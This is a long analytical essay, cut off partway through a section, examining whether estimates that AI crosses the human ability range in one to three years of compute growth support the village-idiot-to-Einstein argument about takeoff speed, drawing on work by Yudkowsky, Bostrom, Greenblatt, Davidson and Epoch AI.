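# Do crossing times of one to three years support the village-idiot-to-Einstein argument?

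## What the village-idiot-to-Einstein argument claims

The village-idiot-to-Einstein argument concerns how fast artificial intelligence will improve once it reaches human level. It starts from the observation that people differ very little from one another compared with how much they all differ from animals, or from minds that engineers might one day build. Many readers concluded that AI would spend a long time below human level and then pass through the whole range of human ability almost at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could endanger humanity, published the picture behind the argument in 2008. "Village idiot" is simply Yudkowsky's label for the bottom of the human range.

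A more recent calculation estimates how long AI would take to cross the human range. It assumes that an AI at the top of the range takes between 100 and 10,000 times as much computing to train as one at the bottom. At recent rates of growth in computing and improvement in algorithms, AI would cover that distance in about one to three years. People have used the village-idiot-to-Einstein picture to make at least three different arguments, so whether this estimate supports the argument depends on which one is meant.

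### The two scales

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) begins with two diagrams he used to draw in lectures. The first is the scale of everyday life, a line with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. People deal socially only with other people, so they only have practice ranking human minds. The second is the scale he thought relevant to AI. The mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein are all near its left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues to the right with nothing familiar on it.

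His reason is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He calls whatever genetic differences separate them "engine tweaks", and says the distance between them "in the space of brain designs" is tiny compared with the distance from either to a chimpanzee. He adds that a chimp could not tell the two men apart. The list of shared organs supports the argument less than it seems to, since a mouse has versions of the same parts. The argument depends mainly on the idea that the differences between people are small adjustments to one working design.

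Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. At twelve, he had read science fiction about planet-sized computers called Jupiter Brains, and he expected to find those at the right of the scale. He also reports Carl Shulman's observation that some academics seem to space mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman and Einstein evenly along the line, with Einstein beyond the transhuman.

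Yudkowsky admits that arguing from fiction is a fallacy, but the reply has a second problem that he does not mention. If a planet-sized mind is possible, the line extends far past Einstein, and any finite gap looks small on a long enough line. That still doesn't tell us how far Einstein is from the village idiot, which was Hofstadter's point.

The essay has a better argument for the long line than Jupiter Brains, which is that human brains do science inefficiently. Evolution fitted the human brain for hunting on the savanna and for disputes over meat, and Einstein had to repurpose his for physics. A human brain needs trillions of synapses to multiply two three-digit numbers. If an important insight can take as little as five minutes, a thinker awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them in a month, and no human comes near that. So a mind could be far better than Einstein's at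 science without exotic hardware, by using the hardware it had more efficiently. But the essay gives no rate of progress, date or duration.

### What the line measures

When the essay appeared, Anna Salamon pointed out to Yudkowsky that one could graph either how much design effort it takes to build a mind or how much that mind can accomplish, and that the two graphs might look different. On the first graph, the gap between chimp and human is clearly much larger than any gap between humans, since the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. This is less clear on the second graph, especially if one compares absolute differences in achievement rather than ratios.

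Yudkowsky granted that the scales were distinct but doubted that they diverged as much as his critics supposed. He wanted the line to represent whatever in a mind generates accomplishments, not the accomplishments themselves. His example was two clones of Einstein with the same education, one of whom ends up in an asylum while the other does physics. Their accomplishments would differ enormously even though their minds would be nearly the same.

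AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, makes the same distinction between performance and development effort in *The range of human intelligence*. On performance, its researchers agree with Hofstadter. They cite William Shockley's 1957 finding that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Both examples compare only people who were already skilled enough to take part. The researchers also point to board games, where programs took decades to get from weak human play to the best. They caution that some of the spread in performance may come from training or from skills that have little to do with general ability.

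Even on a single measure, comparing ratios can give the opposite result from comparing differences. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander (2017) looks for a measure that covers both animals and people and settles, without much confidence, on the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. As a ratio, the step from mouse to chimp (a factor of five) is bigger than the step from chimp to human (a factor of three). As a difference, it is smaller, at two units compared with five. Alexander also cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread nearly as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. He acknowledges that brain volume is a poor proxy for intelligence, but it is a physical measure on which the variation among humans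 is not negligible.

A more radical objection is that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objects to treating intelligence as a quantity with one well-defined value, and says that the expectation of a quick passage to superhuman intelligence depends heavily on that idealization. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly criticizes what it calls the linear model. It argues that a very capable AI may still fail at tasks that look trivial, and that an excellent IQ score doesn't justify conclusions about other kinds of ability. If that is right, an AI can be below the village idiot in one respect and above Einstein in another at the same time, and the date on which it "reaches" either depends on the task one picks.

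### From a picture to a forecast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the wider scale to many more readers in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the caption to his version of the diagram, he repeats that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds". He also adds a claim about time that is not in Yudkowsky's essay, that building a machine as smart as a village idiot will "almost certainly prove harder and take longer" than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human.

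Bostrom uses the diagram in the book to discuss what he calls recalcitrance, meaning how hard it is to make a system smarter by working on it. He worries that people will misjudge it. Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 6* that observers may overestimate the recalcitrance of AI systems below human level if they see all of them as just "stupid". An AI could improve steadily from mouse level to chimp level without impressing anyone, and the last short stretch would then look like a leap. This claim is about what people will notice, and it is compatible with perfectly even progress.

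The caption is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares two durations without limiting either. If research took seventy years to reach the village idiot and another forty to get well past Einstein, the caption would still be true.

Reviewers of the book interpreted the same page differently. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Miles Brundage (2015) reads it as saying that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. That is a claim about distance and about the space above us. Davis reads it as a claim about how long each stretch of AI development will take. Both readings are fair, but they are different claims, and in all there are three claims that need to be separated.

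The headroom claim is that minds could be far more intelligent than Einstein, so a scale of intelligence that ends with him is parochial. Most of the 2008 essay is about this claim, and the material on Jupiter Brains and wasted neurons supports it.

The small-step claim is that the village idiot and Einstein lie close together, either in design or in the effort it takes to get an AI from one level to the other. Yudkowsky argues that they are close in design. AI Impacts disputes that this makes them close in development effort. Its researchers compare the differences between people to damage in a machine. Smashing one part, picked blindly, will often make a machine run worse, but that doesn't show that its designers had an easy job or that bolting on extra parts at random would make it run better. In an extreme case, a brain-dead person has much the same cognitive architecture as a living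 one, yet nobody would infer that an AI at the first level is nearly at the second. If ordinary variation between people comes largely from harmful mutations, Einstein may simply have had fewer broken parts, and the similarity of human brains would not show how hard the unbroken version is to build.

The quick-crossing claim, the one that frightened people, is that AI will take little time to get from village idiot to Einstein. In Alexander's version, which is the most vivid, if AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030, then for all anyone knows it could reach the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. He goes on to doubt this. Yudkowsky has since treated the claim as one he held, conceding in 2025 that he had misjudged how long the crossing would take.

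The quick-crossing claim does not follow from the small-step claim alone. Written out, the inference needs three lines:

1. The step from village idiot to Einstein is small.
2. AI advances through that part of the scale at a high rate.
3. Therefore AI takes little time to cross it.

The middle line is the missing premise, because a short distance can take a long time to cross if progress is slow. Davis noticed this gap in 2014. He accepts that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny next to the difference between man and mouse, and calls this "true and important", but he denies that it tells us which stretch of AI development will take longer. He argues that progress might even slow, because exceptional minds are so much rarer and researchers therefore know less about the processes that made Einstein exceptional than about those that everyone shares.

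A made-up example in Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) shows how much the crossing time depends on the rate of AI progress. He imagines an extended IQ scale with the chimp at 30, the village idiot at 60, the average human at 100 and Einstein at 200, though he stresses that real IQ does not work this way. He then keeps this spacing fixed and varies the speed of AI progress. In the slow version, AI reaches the village idiot in 2050 and Einstein in 2120, gaining two points a year. In the fast version, it reaches the village idiot in the same year and Einstein in 2055, gaining 28 points a year.

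A wide gap would not guarantee a slow crossing either. Alexander noted this in his later essay, after the history of chess programs had half persuaded him that the human range was immense. If evolution produced such a large range in such a short time, then intelligence may be easy to scale once the basic design exists. He compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but then easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. Steady progress would take a long time to cross a wide range, but the width is also some reason to expect that progress will not stay steady.

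### Putting units on the step

To replace the snail with a calculation, we need to measure the distance and the speed in a common unit. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Because the quantities grow by multiplication, people count them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of 100 and four are a factor of 10,000.

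The human range is the span of performance from a weak human to the best human, on one task or across many. The endpoints have to be named each time because a range that starts at the average professional is much narrower than one that starts at the village idiot. A single task may have a natural unit of performance. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Test scores are commonly compared in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of spread; in a normal distribution, about 84% of people score below the mark one SD above the average. The compute width of the range is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute that separate an AI at the bottom from an AI at the top, with the algorithms held fixed.

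Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less training compute. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Scott Aaronson describes continuing advances of this kind as simulating extra orders of magnitude of compute and data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI at the village-idiot level takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train and an AI at Einstein's level takes 10²⁶. The compute width is two OOMs. Suppose that developers put five times more compute into their largest training run each year, and that better algorithms are worth another factor of two each year. Five times two is ten, so effective compute grows by one OOM a year. The crossing time, meaning the calendar time between the first AI at the bottom of the range and the first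 at the top, is the width divided by the growth rate:

crossing time = 2 OOMs ÷ 1 OOM per year = 2 years.

At the end of those two years, the largest run uses 25 times the compute with algorithms four times as efficient, so effective compute has grown by the required factor of 100. The same two OOMs would take twenty years if effective compute grew by one OOM a decade, or two days if it grew by one OOM a day.

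The formula also shows what an observed crossing time can be evidence for. It is direct evidence about the quick-crossing claim, which is a claim about that time. It is only indirect evidence about the small-step claim, because the width of the range can't be worked out from the time without knowing the growth rate. A crossing of two years fits a narrow range with modest growth, but it fits equally well a range of ten OOMs with effective compute growing by five OOMs a year. The crossing time is no evidence about the headroom claim, because the size of the space above Einstein doesn't depend on how long AI takes to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

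### Through the human range, and beyond it

The time AI takes to cross the human range, from village idiot to Einstein, is easy to confuse with the time it takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence, an AI that vastly outperforms the best human minds in every significant field. "Takeoff" normally refers to some version of the second period, though authors choose different start and end points. Bostrom's takeoff begins when a system reaches the human baseline for individual intelligence. In Grace's summary of his chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

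Alexander's FAQ dates superintelligence separately from Einstein-level AI. The slow version puts superintelligence in 2190, seventy years after Einstein level, and the quick version puts it in 2060. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) likewise refers to the step from human level to superintelligence, which he says is likely to be much quicker than reaching human level. In one scenario he describes, the step takes weeks or hours.

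The reasons for expecting speed also differ. AI is expected to pass through the human range quickly because the village idiot and Einstein are so close together on the scale. Bostrom relies mostly on other mechanisms to explain rapid progress beyond that range. He sets the rate of improvement equal to optimization power, the effort and skill going into the work, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system. A machine that reads as well as a ten-year-old but far faster could absorb the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Success would attract money, researchers and hardware. Eventually the system would contribute more to its own improvement than everyone outside it, which Bostrom calls the crossover.

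He illustrates the last of these with a small model. Before the crossover, outsiders supply a constant effort *c*, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence *I*, and so

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*,

which is ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom sets *c* so that *I* doubles every 18 months. At the crossover the system's own effort, which he takes to be equal to *I*, has grown to match *c*, and from there the equation is

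d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months the system's capacity has grown a thousandfold. In the model, capacity becomes infinite at 18 months, but Bostrom does not take this literally, since physical limits would intervene. He offers the model only as an illustration, says that the true shape of the recalcitrance curve is not well characterized, and concludes that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded".

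Those equations don't include the village idiot or Einstein, but the crossing time depends on where the crossover falls relative to them. If it lies beyond Einstein, human developers do most of the work of advancing AI through the human range, at their own pace, and we can learn little about the later feedback from how long they take. If it lies between the two, the second half of the crossing should go faster than the first.

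Bostrom's caption covers two stretches, from the village idiot to Einstein and from Einstein to a machine much smarter than any human. The calculation of one to three years stops at Einstein, so even if it is exactly right, it covers only the first stretch.

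## How wide the human range is in training compute

The calculation of one to three years starts from a compute width of two to four OOMs. A direct way to measure that width would be to train a series of models with the same algorithms and steadily more compute, and to find where each one falls in the distribution of human ability. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, takes a less direct route. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he estimates how many SDs of human ability an AI gains from each OOM of effective compute. The width then follows by division:

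compute width = span of human ability in SDs ÷ SDs gained per OOM.

Greenblatt estimated the rate for another purpose, to picture an AI six OOMs beyond the point where AI can do all AI research. He calls the essay speculative and says his main figure of 1.2 SDs per OOM means "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". His evidence comes from language models, a Go program and human brains, and the highest rate he derives is about six times the lowest.

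### Exam scores of language models

Greenblatt first compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models, on exams where the spread of human scores is known. He converts each model's percentile into SDs using the normal curve. Moving from the median to the 84th percentile is a gain of one SD, and so is moving from the 84th to the 98th. GPT-4 gained 0.5 SD on the reading and maths parts of the SAT, the American college entrance test. On the GRE, the test for graduate schools, it gained 1.0 SD in the quantitative part and 1.4 in the verbal part. It gained 1.2 SDs on the law school test (LSAT) and 1.9 on AP calculus, an exam for advanced school students. The GRE verbal figure may be too low, because GPT-4 was already close to full marks and could not have gained much more.

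The compute side of the comparison is rougher. Greenblatt starts from an estimate that GPT-3.5 took about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, and notes that it cost about a twentieth as much per token (a word or piece of a word) when it came out. He infers that GPT-3.5 was about ten times smaller than GPT-4 and trained for about as long. Because that is a slightly inefficient use of compute, he puts the effective difference at 10 to 30 times, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs.

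The five gains average 1.2 SDs, which works out to 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM, but the results vary widely by exam. The SAT result alone could mean as little as 0.3 SD per OOM, and the calculus result as much as 1.9. At those rates, an AI would need anywhere from fewer than three OOMs to fifteen to improve by 5 SDs. If the calculation had used only one of these exams, the choice of exam would have affected the estimate more than any other step.

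The figure is similar for OpenAI's later "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Greenblatt finds that o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview and that o3 was about 1 SD better than o1. This held on both Codeforces, a programming contest site, and the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Greenblatt has no such statement for the step from o1-preview to o1, but thinks a factor of ten is plausible.

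Here he counts only the compute used for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. He leaves out pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If total training compute grew by less than a factor of ten at each step, the gain per OOM of total compute was more than 1 SD and the human range is narrower than it appears from these models. But the practice problems were in mathematics and programming, the same subjects as the tests, so the gains in other subjects may have been smaller.

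Both comparisons support a figure of about 1 SD per OOM. Greenblatt settles on 1.2 partly because he combines the language-model data with evidence from brain size, which gives much higher rates. In his scheme, the same OOM also provides three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast, so developers who put the whole OOM into ability would presumably get somewhat more than 1.2 SDs.

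Another problem with any rate based on pairs of models is that training compute is only a loose guide to ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many models on one scale of capability, gives the example of GPT-5. It performed about as well as Grok 4, released a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute. By Greenblatt's rate, that fivefold difference (0.7 OOM) should be worth about 0.8 SD. Effective compute is meant to account for such cases by crediting GPT-5 with better algorithms, but the only evidence here for the size of that credit is that the two models performed alike.

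Greenblatt also doubts that SDs are the right unit near the top of the human range. He proposes a rank rule instead, in which each OOM improves an AI's rank among human professionals by a factor of 20. In a profession of two million people, climbing from the median to first place means improving in rank by a factor of a million, which takes log(1,000,000) ÷ log(20), or 4.6 OOMs. This stretches the rule a little, since Greenblatt proposes it only for roughly the top quarter. The SD rule gives nearly the same total, 4.2 OOMs, but puts less of it near the top. Going from 1,000th place to first takes about 1.4 OOMs by the SD rule and 2.3 by the rank rule.

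He prefers SDs overall, mainly because the rank rule seems to make progress too slow once AI is beyond the best humans. But he suspects the rank rule is more accurate around the level of the best humans, given how long AI has historically taken to cross the human range. If he is right, the last part of the range before Einstein takes more compute than a constant rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM implies.

### AlphaGo Zero's training run

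In Go, a single program passed through much of the human range during one training run, so there is no need to compare models built in different ways. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe how DeepMind's program began with random moves and learned by playing only against itself. A neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations improved on them, and training adjusted the network to predict the improved moves and the eventual winner. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

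Greenblatt estimated the program's Elo ratings by eye from the training curve in the original research paper. At hour 15 the program was at about 2400 Elo, which he takes to be the level of the 1,000th best human player. At hour 40 it was at about 4000, somewhat better than the best human. If compute is proportional to time, reaching the second level took 40 ÷ 15 = 2.7 times as much compute as reaching the first, a difference of 0.43 OOM. In a field of 100,000 players, the 1,000th best and the best are about 1.9 SDs apart. Dividing 1.9 by 0.43 gives about 4.5 SDs per OOM, which Greenblatt rounds to 4.

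He then gives several reasons to think this is too high, and ends up with a range of 2 to 4.

- The program at hour 15 was partway through a longer run. Its network was not the best size for 15 hours of training, and the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, had not yet come down. A run designed to reach 2400 Elo cheaply would probably have got there with less compute, which makes the true distance to 4000 longer.
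- The final version of AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach both ratings.
- The original AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games, probably crossed the human range much more slowly. Greenblatt offers this as a guess from circumstantial evidence.
- Much of the program's strength came from searching ahead during play. Without the search, he thinks the rate might be close to 1 SD per OOM.

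Using the same paper, Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* found that each doubling of AlphaGo Zero's training compute added 300 to 700 Elo points, which supports the discount. Greenblatt's two readings imply more than 1,100 points per doubling. With Davidson's figures, climbing from 2400 to 4000 Elo would take 0.7 to 1.6 OOMs, a rate of 1.2 to 2.8 SDs per OOM. The low end matches Greenblatt's figure for language models, so language models and Go AIs may differ less than the figures of 1.2 and 4 suggest.

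In Davidson's figures, the width of the range also depends heavily on who counts as the weakest player. He puts an intermediate amateur about 2,800 Elo points below the best player in the world, a gap of 1 to 3 OOMs of training compute. If the range starts just below professional level, at an Elo rating of 2400, the gap is half as many points and 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

### Brain size and IQ

Greenblatt's highest rates come from human brains. People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests, and Greenblatt extrapolates from this to ask what a brain ten times larger would gain:

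1. A brain 1 SD larger than average goes with an IQ about 0.3 SD higher.
2. One SD of brain size is about 12% of brain volume.
3. It takes about 20 successive increases of 12% to make a brain ten times larger.
4. Twenty increases at 0.3 SD each add up to 6 SDs of IQ.

To convert this to SDs per OOM, he has to decide how training compute scales with brain size. If the two are proportional, the rate is 6 SDs per OOM. But developers usually train a model ten times larger on about ten times as much data, which multiplies training compute by 100. The 6 SDs are then spread over two OOMs, so the rate is 3 SDs per OOM.

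Davidson made almost the same calculation. He starts from a gain of 4.5 IQ points for a brain 10% larger, so a tenfold increase in size is worth about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. This takes two OOMs of training compute if data grows with brain size, and one if it doesn't. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an anonymous reviewer of his work argues for one, because the reviewer knows of no evidence that people with larger brains learn from more experience than other people. Across species, though, animals with more cortical neurons do take longer to develop, as if they were training on more data. A cat takes two weeks to reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist, and a human takes eight months.

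It is also unclear how the number of connections grows with brain volume. Greenblatt suggests that larger brains may have more synapses for their size, which would lower the rate. He gives 5 SDs per OOM if a brain 12% larger has 19% more synapses, though his own calculation gives about 4. Davidson instead cites Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), who counted neurons in 94 human brains and found that 85% more volume went with only 61% more neurons. If neurons are what matters, the same gain in IQ comes from a smaller increase in compute, which raises the rate.

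More fundamentally, the correlation between brain size and IQ may not be causal. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways. Harmful mutations may do the same, and AI Impacts similarly suggests that Einstein had fewer broken parts. Greenblatt mentions both ageing and mutations, and puts little weight on the whole comparison.

The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the brain sizes anyone has observed. By these figures, a gain of 5 SDs in IQ requires a brain more than six times larger than average, which no human has. A correlation of 0.3 means that brain size accounts for only about 9% of the variation in IQ, so outstanding people must owe most of their advantage to something else. The calculation therefore estimates how much extra brain would produce an advantage equal to Einstein's, rather than how Einstein differed from his neighbours, and it assumes that the weak relationship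 among normal brains continues at much larger sizes.

### Widths for different endpoints

To convert these rates into widths, we need the human range in SDs. Greenblatt's example is a profession of two million people whose ability follows a normal distribution. Someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, at 2 SDs about 50,000th, at 3 SDs about 2,700th and at 4 SDs 63rd. The best person is just under 5 SDs above the median. The range from a weak member of the profession, 2 SDs below the median, to 5 SDs above it therefore covers 7 SDs. Greenblatt also considers a range of 3 SDs within an AI company, from the median employee, whom he places 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field, to the best few researchers, whom he places 4.5 SDs above it.

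The table gives the compute width in OOMs for each of these ranges.

| Evidence | SDs per OOM | Median employee to best few at an AI company (3 SDs) | Median to best of two million (5 SDs) | Weak member to best of two million (7 SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | about 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Greenblatt's overall figure | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 1.3 to 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.5 |
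| Brain size and IQ | 3 to 6 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.8 to 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.3 |

The widths range from half an OOM to seven OOMs, or from a factor of three to a factor of ten million. "Two to four" is a reasonable summary if you use Greenblatt's overall figure and start at the median professional or a little higher. Starting from a weak professional instead makes the width nearly six OOMs.

The range in Yudkowsky's diagram is wider than any of these, since the village idiot does not belong to a skilled profession. Suppose that Einstein is the best of eight billion people, about 6.3 SDs above the average, and that the village idiot is 2 SDs below it. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, they are about seven OOMs apart. At the rates from brain size, they are between 1.4 and 2.8 OOMs apart. These estimates are based on the assumptions that the normal curve holds at its extremes and that every SD requires the same amount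 of compute. Greenblatt prefers the rank rule near the top, which is a reason to doubt the second assumption.

The calculation from brain size gives the narrowest range. It is also the closest to Yudkowsky's reasoning, since he argued that the village idiot and Einstein are close together because their brains are built alike. By Greenblatt's overall figure, the language-model data make the range from median to best between 2.5 and 5 times as wide in OOMs. Despite their faults, these data are more relevant to a forecast about AI progress because they come from the kind of machine being forecast. Greenblatt also gives them more weight, although he expects AI to move closer to the returns seen in human brains as it advances, at least once it is well beyond human level.

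Even the brain-based figures don't match Yudkowsky's picture, in which the gap between two humans is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a chimpanzee. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that the step from chimp to human is worth 1 to 2 OOMs of training compute, based on a brain about three times larger and a further factor of about three for better "software". In the table, the distance from the median professional to the best is nearly as large, at 0.8 to 1.7 OOMs. Perhaps the extrapolation from brain size to IQ exaggerates the width of the human range, or perhaps compute is a poor measure of what separates humans from chimps. Either way, a narrow range in OOMs isn't enough to show that the village idiot and Einstein are close in intelligence relative to the gap between humans and chimps.

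### The gap between tasks

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, also gives a best guess of four OOMs, but for a different quantity. He estimates the increase in effective compute needed to go from training an AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to training one that can perform all of them, and he considers anything from one to eight OOMs plausible. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, and counts an AI as able to do a task if organizations could profitably adapt their work within a year to use the AI for it.

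Davidson explains the idea with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape that AI is slowly flooding. The height of the land represents how hard a task is for AI, and in Davidson's version its area represents the task's economic value. Davidson asks how much further the water has to rise after it has covered a fifth of the land. The village-idiot-to-Einstein question is instead about how much better one person is than another at the same task. An AI that can do 20% of tasks need not resemble a weak human. Davidson points out that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally.

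Some of Davidson's evidence concerns differences between tasks. In Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of the scores of successive GPT models on a set of language benchmarks, the first benchmark to pass 90% does so with four or five OOMs less compute than the last. Davidson reduces this gap to three OOMs because training methods have become more efficient, then adds two because jobs vary more than benchmarks do. He also compares AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, with GPT-1, an early language model. The two networks were of similar size, but AlphaStar took about 10,000 times as much compute to train.

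The rest of his evidence is about differences in ability, including the same Go results and brain measurements that Greenblatt uses. He gets about one OOM from Go and about four from GPT-2 and GPT-3. He reasons that GPT-3 was a large improvement on GPT-2 and that about two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. He accepts that evidence from a single domain, especially Go, underestimates the gap he wants to estimate, but he still includes it in his overall estimate.

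The anonymous reviewer thinks Davidson should not use evidence from within one domain. The reviewer calls it "fundamentally the wrong sort of thing" to use, because AI has already passed through the whole human range in some domains and has barely entered it in others. A single domain can overstate the width of the human range, since only the very best Go players earn a living from the game and much of the spread among the others comes from practice and motivation. It can also greatly understate the width, because it ignores how much harder some domains are for AI than others. The reviewer accepts IQ and brain size as a loose lower bound, but argues that when several lower bounds disagree, one should take the highest rather than an average, which makes Davidson's four OOMs look too low.

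This objection matters for Greenblatt's widths too, if we use them to forecast when AI in general will go from village idiot to Einstein. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human range is four OOMs wide in both writing and laboratory science, but that science is harder for AI, so its range starts where the range for writing ends. An AI then needs four OOMs to go from the worst human writer to the best, but eight to go from the worst writer to the best scientist. Measuring from the point where AI matches the worst scientist brings the width back to four OOMs, but by then the AI writes as well as any human, and hardly anyone would call it a village idiot.

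In answering the comparison with chimps, the reviewer explains why this problem is worse for AI than for animals. The reviewer would expect steadily growing primate brains to overtake humans in everything at roughly the same time, within about a factor of two in size, because primates share our cognitive architecture. AI has a different architecture, so it is likely to become useful in many domains long before it surpasses people in all of them. Yudkowsky inferred from people's shared design that they are close together in intelligence. AI does not share that design, so there is no particular reason to expect it to reach the human range in every domain at once.

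Modellers still don't agree on a width. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, assumes that the hardest tasks need nine OOMs more compute than the easiest. This is compute for running an AI, not training it, so the figure can't be compared with Davidson's four OOMs or added to the table, but it does show that other modellers also expect a very large spread between tasks.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) comes closer to Greenblatt's question. One of its inputs is how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, as effective compute grows. To estimate this, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various measures. They estimated slower improvement than their previous model had implied, which means the human range for this skill spans more effective compute.

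Past crossings are probably a better guide to AI than brain volumes are, but a width calculated from them can't be used to check the estimate of one to three years. That width is the crossing time multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute, so dividing it by the same rate only gives back the original crossing time.

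## Dividing the width by the growth of compute

Once we have a width, the rest of the calculation is one division:

crossing time = width in OOMs ÷ growth in OOMs per year.

The base-10 logarithm of an annual growth factor gives the growth in OOMs per year. Training compute that grows by a factor of five a year grows by log(5), or 0.70 OOMs. Separate growth factors multiply, so their OOMs add. If better algorithms also make each unit of compute three times as effective every year, effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 OOMs. The table shows the results for widths of two and four OOMs.

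| What grows | Factor per year | OOMs per year | Years to cross 2 OOMs | Years to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar alone | 1.49 | 0.17 | 12 | 24 |
| Computing power of new AI chips sold | 2.5 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5 | 0.70 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Training compute, plus algorithms at 3 times a year | 15 | 1.18 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Training compute, plus algorithms at 6 times a year | 30 | 1.48 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

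Only the last two rows give "one to three years". That estimate depends on using growth in effective compute. Growth in hardware and spending alone gives about three to six years.

Effective compute is the right divisor in principle, because Redwood Research also states the width in effective compute, but the units match less well in practice. Greenblatt's rates for OpenAI's reasoning models count only the compute used for reinforcement learning, while the fivefold trend counts all training compute. His comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 mostly reflects a difference in raw compute, but GPT-4 probably also had better algorithms. If so, more than 1 to 1.5 OOMs of effective compute separated the two models, each OOM added less ability than he calculated, and the human range is wider.

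The crossing time also depends on the choice of endpoints. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, the distance from Yudkowsky's village idiot to Einstein is about seven OOMs. Crossing it would take 4.7 years at the fastest rate in the table, or ten years counting only the growth in training compute.

### Training compute

The fivefold figure comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that collects data on AI development. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times a year. With no algorithmic progress, that interval puts the crossing time between 2.6 and 6.6 years.

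About three-quarters of the growth in training compute, the hardware side of the calculation, comes from companies' willingness to spend more each year. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 OOM, while chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 OOM. Together these make 0.71 OOM a year, which almost exactly matches the growth in compute.

According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, spending on compute has kept growing, by a factor of four a year at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and by a factor of three at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These are company totals, so they don't show how much went into any single training run.

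### Algorithmic progress

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They give each model a capability score *C*, based on its results across many benchmarks, and relate it to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

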